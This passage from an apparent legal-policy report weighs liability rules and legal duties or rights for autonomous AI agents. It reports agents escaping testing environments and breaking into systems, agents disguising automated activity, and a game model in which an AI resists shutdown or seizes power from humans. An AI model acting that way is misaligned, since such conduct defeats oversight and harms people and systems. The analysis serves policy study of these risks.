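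As first introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained only the bar on arguing that an AI acted by itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI. Senators then clarified that defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code now includes that clause. The clause is fair to a company whose agent somebody else hijacked, but it also lets much of the barred argument back in. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do, which sounds more convincing the more independent the agent is.

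### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Judges have long been able to limit that argument by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, rather than its exact course. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), two boys jacked up an abandoned boat to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The council that had left the boat there was liable, although it might have expected only that children would climb aboard and fall through the rotten wood.

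Blycha and colleagues cite both cases and apply the principle to AI agents. Agents have publicly exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a company that deploys one ought to know this can happen. They argue that the agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, and that the company therefore cannot use it to deny that the harm was foreseeable. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) likewise considers "a capacious concept of foreseeability" for harm caused by AI.

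Whether a company is liable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges held that the defendants did not have to pay for the fire because they could have foreseen the oil fouling the wharf but not burning it. A court could describe the retired teacher's loss as damage to a stranger's computer, which is foreseeable for almost any agent with internet access. If it instead asked whether the travel company could have foreseen an agent tracing a virus to somebody's home and wiping her photographs, the company would probably win. The broader description fits *Hughes* better. But if an agent that was supposed to book hotels instead talked a customer into harming himself, that might count as a new kind of harm even under a broad description.

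Even if the harm was foreseeable, the teacher would have to show that the travel company was careless. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could authorise an unpredictable agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. The travel company only told its agent to stay within the company's own systems. If software that blocked outside logins was cheap and available, a court could find it careless to rely on an instruction. The teacher would then win, even though nobody was meant to be watching the agent. She would lose if the agent needed open internet access to do its job and no available safeguard would have stopped it.

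### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

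These are allegations. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He added that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Bonta's case concerns OpenAI's own decisions about testing, monitoring and publicity, so he does not have to show that anyone at the company was directing the agents. Because the state accuses OpenAI of losing control of them, the company can hardly use that as an excuse.

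The suit asks for court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. But Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of its repairs.

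### Liability without fault for developers

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would make developers pay for harm their AI causes, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably consider whether a developer had run the standard safety tests, but not whether it should have trained a poorly understood model at all.

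American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* explains that such an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, so the main issue is the size of the risk. The doctrine fits developers better than their customers, since renting an agent to fix a website is becoming common. It is also a poor fit for purely financial harm, such as an agent emptying a stranger's bank account.

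Strict liability deters a developer only up to the value of what the developer can lose. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If $100 million of extra safety work would halve the risk, it would save the public an expected $500 million but the developer only $5 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip the work.

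Weil proposes charging developers for the disaster in advance, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have gone much worse. Suppose the same model has a one-in-ten chance of causing such an accident. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for it, the developer's expected payment is $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. Halving the risk of disaster would halve the award and save the developer an expected $500 million, so the safety work is now worth paying for.

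The award in this example takes everything the developer owns. If the smaller accident had only a one-in-100 chance, the court would have to award $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil acknowledges this limit. If there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, punitive damages probably cannot deter the worst risks.

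### Calculating the punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part, 100 of whom suffer $100,000 of harm each. If deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would divide that amount among the 100 victims, giving each $20 million on top of their compensation.

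Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* turns this into a formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- C_P is this victim's compensation, and C_T is the total compensation the developer could have expected to owe to everyone.
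- E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and E_A is the average of that measure across all the injuries. If a precaution halves both the injury and the risk of disaster, the measure is 1. If it halves the injury but cuts the risk of disaster by only a tenth, the measure is 0.2.

Without the last fraction, a developer could escape punitive damages by eliminating small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the disaster just as likely.

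In the clinical-trial example, the developer would have expected to pay the full $2 billion only if an accident like the trial was bound to happen. If the chance was one in ten, it would have expected to pay just $200 million. The formula corrects for this as long as C_T is the compensation expected beforehand, because a smaller C_T produces a larger award. But Weil suggests that courts could in practice use the harm the system actually did instead, which would bring the shortfall back.

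N is the hardest figure to estimate. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and, if so, how likely it would be to cause them. Two experts who put the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2 and 0.02 percent would disagree by $1.8 billion on the amount owed. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk rests on such estimates, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. That is true, but an estimate used to set the amount owed has to be more precise than one that only justifies caution.

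American law would also have to change. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He thinks courts have the power to make these changes but that legislation is more likely to do so. A statute could also set the rule before the first accident, when developers can still act on it.

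### Insurance and useful products

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money instead. This would help when developers underestimate their own risks, because they would have to pay premiums before any accident. But an insurer would charge for the risk of disaster only if its policy covered the punitive damages as well as the compensation. Weil accepts that insurers would also need better ways to measure what a model might do.

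Developers might respond by withholding useful products. Weil answers that they would do so only when the expected harm outweighs the benefits, which is when society should want them to hold back. This is persuasive if the developer collects most of the benefits. But if a model helps to find a cure that many companies then sell cheaply, its developer bears all the risk and receives little of the gain, so it may withhold a model that would leave the public better off. Weil proposes that governments subsidise such work directly rather than let developers leave their victims uncompensated. Whether that works depends on legislators funding the right research.

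Weil also points out that negligence law rewards developers only for adopting established precautions, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to invent better ones. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that developers should be liable for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to it. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough in a field whose main technical problems are unsolved, and that nobody can sue after the worst catastrophes.

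### Judging the AI as if it were human

State legislators have proposed a simpler kind of liability without fault. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable, even if they were careful, when an AI system injures someone through conduct that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal in an adult human. A developer could not argue that AI systems have no mental states. A court would presume that the system had the state of mind a human would have had in acting the same way, unless the developer proved otherwise.

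Under this rule the teacher could recover damages from the developer, because a human who guessed her password and wiped her disk would have committed a wrong. But the bill applies only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system was at fault. If the travel company had carelessly left its agent running and then gone out of business, the developer could avoid liability by blaming the travel company, and nobody would pay the teacher.

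The developer is also not liable if its system met the standard of care for humans who do the same work. This makes sense while machines are less safe than people. Once they are much safer, most of the remaining accidents will be ones that a careful human might also have had, so developers will have little legal reason to improve further. The EU's expert group avoided this problem by leaning towards comparing systems with other machines at that point.

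The Rhode Island General Assembly quoted Weil supporting a 2025 version of the bill. A committee appears to have held the 2026 version for further study in March, according to BillTrack50. A New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to non-users. It was in committee in January, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

### Finding out whose agent it was

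These rules all require a victim to find a defendant. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent whose name appears in the logs.

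Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each act of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the system that caused the harm. Holding people and companies responsible for AI requires only thin identity.

Even that will be hard to establish, because people who make or use agents have a reason to keep them difficult to trace. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity. Baker McKenzie reports that in one American lawsuit, an online marketplace alleged that the developer of a browser agent disguised its automated activity as human browsing. The marketplace won a preliminary order against the agent, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

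Arbel and colleagues also argue that thin identity is not enough, because principals may be dead, abroad, insolvent or hard to find, and even a careful principal cannot predict or watch everything an agent does. The last point is a strong criticism of negligence law, which depends on what the principal should have done. It is weaker against strict liability, because a company that cannot predict its agents can still limit their permissions, buy insurance or use fewer of them.

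The register that Blycha and colleagues propose would supply thin identity. They point out that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They also think strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a system like this one to manage and insure the risk. This may be too pessimistic, since businesses already insure against what their employees do, although an insurer needs to know which agents a policy covers.

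When agents from several firms cause harm together, a register can show which firms were involved but not what each agent contributed. Legislators could make one firm pay the victim in full and leave it to recover shares from the others. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility of strict liability for whoever is responsible for the agent that directs the rest. In the story about the home network, the responsible person might be the householder, who only tapped "Yes". The company that supplied the directing agent could do more than the householder to prevent the harm and is more likely to be able to pay.

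### What the measures leave open

The table applies the five-question test to each measure, for an agent that works without human review.

| Measure | Whom does it address? | Can they change the outcome? | Can a victim prove her case? | Can they pay? | Does it reward autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on the autonomy defence | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Usually | No more easily than before | Not guaranteed | Less than before, though foreseeability is still open to argument |
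| Foreseeability by kind of harm | Anyone whose carelessness is in question | Yes, if a precaution was available | More easily, but she must still show carelessness | Not guaranteed | Less, because unpredictability is no longer an excuse |
| Strict liability with punitive damages and insurance | Mainly developers | Yes, through design, testing and the decision to release | Yes for compensation, but punitive damages need a disputed estimate | Yes for insured losses, but for disasters only if smaller accidents are common | No |
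| Registration | The person named in the register | Yes, if they can limit or revoke the agent's authority | She can identify a defendant but must prove the rest | Only if registration requires insurance | No, but it may reward staying unregistered |

The measures work better together. If the travel company had needed insurance to register its agent, the teacher could have claimed on the policy after the company closed, provided the cover lasted as long as the agent kept running. Under Weil's rule, she could also have sued the developer, which may well stay in business longer than its customers.

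She would have neither if somebody abroad had built the agent from a freely available model and never registered it. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the model's original developer liable even after someone else had modified it. But if that developer has no assets in her country, she may be unable to enforce the judgment without a treaty. Heavier duties on registered agents also give careless operators more reason not to register them, so a legislature would have to penalise people who run unregistered agents and pay someone to find them.

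## Placing duties and rights on AI systems themselves

Rules for people and companies do little to help the retired teacher if she can't find whoever is behind the agent that wiped her disk. If the agent had refused to break into her server, she would not have needed to find anyone. Some scholars therefore want the law to apply to AI systems directly. The mildest proposal gives them duties but no rights. Other proposals would put an AI system in charge of a company, or let it trade, own property and sue.

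### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that in high-stakes settings the law should require developers to build agents that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. They worry most about government use of AI agents. In one of their hypotheticals, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey that order and might have feared prison, but an agent built only to do what its principal wants has no such reason to refuse.

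The law can impose duties on something that is not a legal person because rights and duties are separable. Infants, for example, have rights but few if any duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the reverse for AI agents, which would be "legal actors" with duties but no rights. The law would attribute an agent's acts to the agent itself and judge them against those duties.

Proponents of giving AI systems legal duties without rights acknowledge that the historical precedent is slavery, and they reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a better model in Spanish law, which gives some entities duties without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has accepted yet can owe tax. This shows that such a legal category is workable, although a human still has to file the tax return.

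The stronger argument for the proposal is that an agent can read a rule and change what it does. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent to a knife. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. Many offences also depend on a state of mind, such as intention. For these, they suggest treating an intention as a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an AI system can have whether or not it feels anything.

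Courts and regulators would enforce these duties mainly against humans. An agent that owns nothing can't pay a fine, so O'Keefe and colleagues would add duties for the people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. Their toughest sample rule makes anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable if it is not law-following. Milder versions require only reasonable care, or apply only to people who knew the agent was not law-following. An agent would have to pass a test before a government could use it in a sensitive role, because officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had induced them to sign.

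A person who guessed the teacher's password and wiped her disk would probably have committed a crime, so a law-following agent should have stopped at the login page. It should have stopped even if no supervisor was watching or the travel company had closed, when a rule that works only through a principal could not have stopped it.

If the agent broke in anyway, she would not have to prove that the travel company was careless under the strictest version of the rule. She would still have to prove that the agent was not law-following, and one break-in might not be enough, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally. A simpler rule would make the company pay whenever its agent did something that would be unlawful for a human, as the Rhode Island bill would require of developers.

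An agent also has to know what situation it is in. In the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's staff had told the models they were in a simulation. Breaking into an imaginary company is not a crime, so a law-following model that believed its instructions might have behaved the same way.

Unclear law is another difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignored its chances of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. A single judge's ruling could then immediately change the behaviour of every agent in the country, so they suggest having a randomly chosen panel of judges decide such disputes.

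More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a worry that AI agents might obey the law too strictly. People put up with many laws, including traffic laws, partly because nobody enforces them perfectly. Agents that never broke a rule could make rarely enforced laws much stricter in practice than legislators intended. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

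Some participants thought ordinary liability would be enough to control private companies. Others pointed out that developers buy insurance and that cyber insurance has apparently done little to improve security. Few disputed that liability deters governments less when they use AI agents instead of human staff, so the case for law-following AI is strongest in the public sector.

### Companies that an AI system could run

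An AI system that controlled a company would have many of a legal person's powers, without any change in the law.

In Shawn Bayern's method, the human members of a limited liability company (LLC) withdraw and leave a program in control. An LLC is an American form of business whose members can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. The company may not survive without members, because many American states have adopted some version of a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, disputes that reading. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

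A founder might not need a company without members to put an algorithm in control. Two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so that neither has a human member. More simply, a human could remain a member but take no interest in what the company does. Lynn LoPucki thought algorithms could already control companies in these ways. He expected criminals to use such arrangements, because American states compete for company registrations and ask little about who is in control.

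Other statutes are stricter. An English company must have at least one human director, and in Delaware every director of a corporation must be human, though this rule does not extend to LLCs. But in 2021 Wyoming let founders put a blockchain program in charge of an LLC, provided that someone could update the program. So whether the law already allows AI-run companies depends on where the company is formed and what type it is. A human director is also a weak safeguard if the director only signs what the program produces.

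If the travel company's agent had belonged to an LLC of its own, the teacher could have sued that LLC even after the travel company closed. But she could collect only what the LLC owned, and founders who expected lawsuits would leave it with very little. A legislature could require such LLCs to carry insurance and name a human who answers for them, but then the AI would no longer be running the LLC alone.

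### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue would make humans safer, not that AI systems deserve those rights. They support this argument with a game-theoretic model in a 2025 manuscript of their article.

The players are humans and an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. The system is hard to switch off, but it could not defeat humanity without risk or loss. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it if humans do it, and means permanently removing humans' power to interfere if the AI does. The numbers measure how much each side gets of what it wants.

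| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If both sides hold back, they get 6,000 between them, the best total in the table. But if the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it expects them to hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 2,000 between them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

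Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates these incentives by making an AI system its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and courts and police will back the company. Threatening the AI with punishment would change nothing, since it already expects to lose everything.

### Why a right to life is not enough

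An obvious remedy is to forbid owners from deleting an AI system or rewriting its goals. Owners could still make it work for them almost all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. With these numbers there is peace, because the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

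But peace is possible only if there is more than 4,000 to divide between humans and the AI. The law in effect takes the 5,000 that humans would have won by attacking alone and gives the AI a share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it. When Salib and Goldstein reduce the 5,000 to 3,999, no version of the right keeps the peace.

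The AI would also find the right hard to trust, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it and could repeal it at any time. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to act while they can still win, and an AI that foresees this will attack first. Even if humans stopped exploiting the AI and left it alone, it would still do better by attacking, with a payoff of 5,000 compared with 3,000 for keeping the peace.

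### How repeated trade could keep the peace

A contract in which each side promised never to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine for a company in return for computing time, and sue if the company refused to provide it. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed trade, 2 if either side breaks the contract and the dispute goes to court, and 1 if there is no trade. Both sides therefore keep their promises.

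Each trade gains a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Unlike a right to life, a right to trade also makes both sides better off, so humans have less reason to take it away.

The AI needs property rights as well, because otherwise anyone could confiscate what it earned. It also needs the right to sue for injuries, or people could force bad terms on it by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve its own abilities, all of which they think would make humans less safe.

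They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis offered the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they concern humans, who cannot copy themselves or expect to stop needing their neighbours, as AI systems might.

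### When an attack ends the game for good

The manuscript's figure of 1,667 trades rests on the odd assumption that a successful attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it had already earned. A real attacker would presumably keep its earnings. If it attacked after 1,667 trades, it would have about 10,000, and more if it also seized its victim's earnings. Past trades would then give it no reason to hold back, and only the prospect of future trades could.

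In the manuscript's three-round example, each side gains 4 per round by cooperating, and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Cooperating in every round earns each side 12, which is more than the 10 from an attack. But if an attacker kept its earnings, it could cooperate for two rounds to gain 8, then attack in the third to gain 10, for a total of 18. Each side could foresee this and would try to attack first, so cooperation would fail from the first round.

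Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed end. It also depends on both sides caring about the future almost as much as the present. They leave the second condition out of their model and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But more rounds are enough only if future trades lose very little value. If each trade is worth 1 percent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, compared with 5,000 for a one-sided attack. Trade is worth more than the attack only if the loss of value is below 0.06 percent per trade.

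An AI that traded thousands of times a day might easily be that patient. But if it traded once a day and expected its owner to replace it within a year, it could expect only about 1,100 from trade. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how likely peace is, but they do show that contract rights would work poorly for an AI that does not expect to last.

Fear could also defeat the scheme because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, each side should attack if it is sure the other will, even with contract rights. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only when it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI systems, because sacrificing that advantage would be evidence that humans mean to cooperate.

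The model also treats all AI systems as one player. If 1,000 separate systems each had a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 percent. Giving most systems good incentives would not be enough if one successful attack ended the game for everyone.

### If human labour loses its value

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could find work even if AI were better at everything. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would give up $500 of work to do it. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant.

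An AI might hire humans for the same reason. Suppose its goal is to find prime numbers and its scarcest resource is computer chips. It can't use a chip to find primes while that chip is controlling a repair robot, so it may prefer to pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need AI chips to live.

If energy is an AI's scarcest resource, and it can maintain the servers with less energy than a human worker uses, then hiring humans wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI's best move would then be to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Peace between humans and AI could therefore depend on which resource is scarcest, which contract law cannot control.

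They suggest two ways to postpone this outcome. The law could stop AI systems from improving at the tasks humans do best. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, which would make an attack less rewarding. Both measures have drawbacks, and neither would restrain an AI powerful enough to win without loss.

### Whether duties need rights

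In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) call private law rights "a necessary prerequisite" for regulating AGI directly. An AI with no property and no future has nothing to lose, so a threat of punishment can't deter it. If it owns property, a court can take that property away. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could then forbid AI systems from buying weapons, running influence campaigns or redesigning their own minds.

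O'Keefe and colleagues think duties can work without rights because their proposal relies on training instead of deterrence. Their agent would obey the law even if it had nothing to lose. The choice between the proposals therefore depends largely on whether developers can reliably train agents to obey the law. If they can, the agents may not need property. If they can't, law-following agents may not be achievable in practice, but Salib and Goldstein's approach would still work on any system that responded rationally to incentives. A legislature could adopt both, since Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights they propose.

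### The debate over personhood in 2025 and 2026

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist. These property rights would be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. But a court can't threaten to take away property that its owner can never lose. If the agent that wiped the teacher's disk owned only its weights and its server, she couldn't collect any damages even if she won her case.

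Stronger rights might also make a dangerous system harder to switch off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, which favours full legal personhood in at least some cases, replies that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) looks to due process and the balancing of rights to reconcile AI rights with safety. One way would be to let officials pause a system immediately but require a hearing before anyone deleted it. That could also help in Salib and Goldstein's game, where shutting an AI down counts as an attack, because an AI that could rely on a fair hearing would have less reason to resist a pause.

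Opponents answer that the law can already hold humans responsible for what AI agents do. For this reason, the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that agents should not become legal persons, however human they seem. They also think the ways programs interact can keep agents under control. For example, a bank's software can reject an agent that has no permission to move money. This describes ordinary commerce well, since an agent there needs an account or a key to do almost anything. It is less reassuring after 2026, when agents from several companies got into systems without permission.

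Chesterman adds that AI can take part in commerce without becoming a legal person. An agent that books a hotel makes the contract for its principal, who has to pay. This seems right for today's agents, but it does not answer Salib and Goldstein. They discuss AI that would trade on its own behalf, and they think being unable to do so is what would make it dangerous.

Another critic, Rajagopalan, argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Spanish inheritance, which can owe tax without being a person, supports the first half. A driverless car that is liable for its own accidents but owns nothing supports the second. Salib and Goldstein could accept much of this. A legislature could give AI systems a narrow right to make and enforce contracts without calling them persons, and their safety argument would not change. Whether an AI system is called a person matters less than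 which rights and duties it has and whether there is money to pay what it owes.

### The states that forbid AI personhood

By the end of 2024, at least three American states had ruled out personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a provision that also covers environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals or the weather.

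These laws reject AI personhood rather than defer the question. That is defensible for today's systems, because a company could use an AI person to avoid liability. But the lists suggest that legislators were thinking mainly of campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals, and may have given AI little separate study. Arguments about whether a river should be a legal person have little to do with who should pay when an AI agent wipes a stranger's disk, and the bans do not assign that liability.

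These bans also leave most of the other proposals open. The legal actors that O'Keefe and colleagues describe are not legal persons, so a state with a ban could probably still impose duties on them. An LLC is a legal person even if an AI runs it, and American states ordinarily recognise companies formed in other states. A bill that Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to addressing AI-run LLCs, because it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers.

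The bans conflict most directly with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since owning property and suing in one's own name are central to legal personhood. A later legislature could repeal a ban, but that would take time, and Salib and Goldstein want the rights in place before dangerous systems arrive. Courts in these states also have less room to work out a limited status case by case, as courts have often done when something new did not fit the existing categories. A legislature that only wanted to stop companies from using AI systems to avoid liability could have said that no AI system's legal status reduces the liability of the people who made or used it. That rule would have prevented the abuse without deciding the legal status of future systems.

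### The proposals under the five questions

The table assumes that nobody reviews what the agent does.

| Proposal | Whom does it address? | Can they change the outcome? | Can a victim prove her case? | Can they pay? | Does it reward autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | The agent, and the people who build or use it | Yes, because the agent can refuse to act | She may have to prove that the agent was not law-following | The agent can't, but its deployer may be able to | Not if the deployer remains liable |
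| AI-run company | The company | Yes, if its program responds to losses | She has a named defendant but must prove the rest | Only what the company owns or insures | Yes, if founders escape liability by leaving |
| Contract, property and tort rights | The AI system | Yes, if it expects to keep trading | She must show which system harmed her | Only if it has assets that a court can seize | Possibly, if its makers are no longer liable |

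Law-following AI is the only one of these proposals that mainly aims to stop the agent before it does harm, so it depends least on finding money for compensation afterwards. It does not address people who deliberately build an agent that ignores the law.

If no person or company behind an agent still exists, the agent's own property may be the only money the teacher can claim. She would still need a reliable way to tell that agent from its copies, and a court would have to reach its assets before it moved them. Property would also let an agent pay for its own servers. The travel company's agent would have stopped when its prepaid server time ran out, but an agent with an income could run for years without an owner. Rights that let victims sue an orphan AI could therefore also increase the number of orphan AIs.

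## Rules that take effect when systems reach a stated level of autonomy

Legislators can write a rule today that applies only once a stated condition holds. Banning AI personhood, as some states do, or giving AI systems rights, as some scholars want, instead requires legislators to decide now about systems that may not exist for years.

### Reviews, triggers and scales

A review clause, like the one in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive, does not change anyone's duties by itself. The reviewer may recommend nothing, and the legislature may ignore any recommendation.

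A trigger clause sets a rule in advance and states the condition that will bring it into effect. For example, a legislature might require insurance for delivery robots once 10,000 of them are on the pavements. Applying the rule would then require counting the robots, but not debating again whether insurance was a good idea.

A scale of autonomy attaches different duties to different levels. Separate rules could apply to robots that a person steers, robots that a person only watches, and robots that nobody watches. A company would then know in advance what duties it would have if it stopped watching its robots.

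### Who answers for a car that drives itself

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until both Houses have approved a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Parliament therefore decided who would be responsible for these vehicles before anyone had worked out exactly how safe they had to be.

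A vehicle travels autonomously under the Act if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A car that keeps its lane while the driver watches the road does not qualify, so the Act avoids the mistake in Nevada's first law. The British minister must also specify where and in what circumstances each self-driving feature qualifies, so a car might count as self-driving only on dry motorways.

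| Situation | Who answers for how the car drives | Who answers for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives, or has to watch the road | The driver | The driver |
| The car drives, and a person in it can take over | The authorised company | That person, for roadworthiness, tolls and taking over when asked |
| The car drives, and nobody in it has to be able to take over | The authorised company | A licensed operator, for detecting and dealing with problems on the journey |

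Every authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be the manufacturer or software developer. This company needs a good reputation and sound finances, and a public register lists it. It has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal.

If the car runs a red light while the person who could take over (the "user-in-charge" in the Act) is looking out of the side window, she commits no offence. The minister can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, and the Act allows fines against companies that break its requirements.

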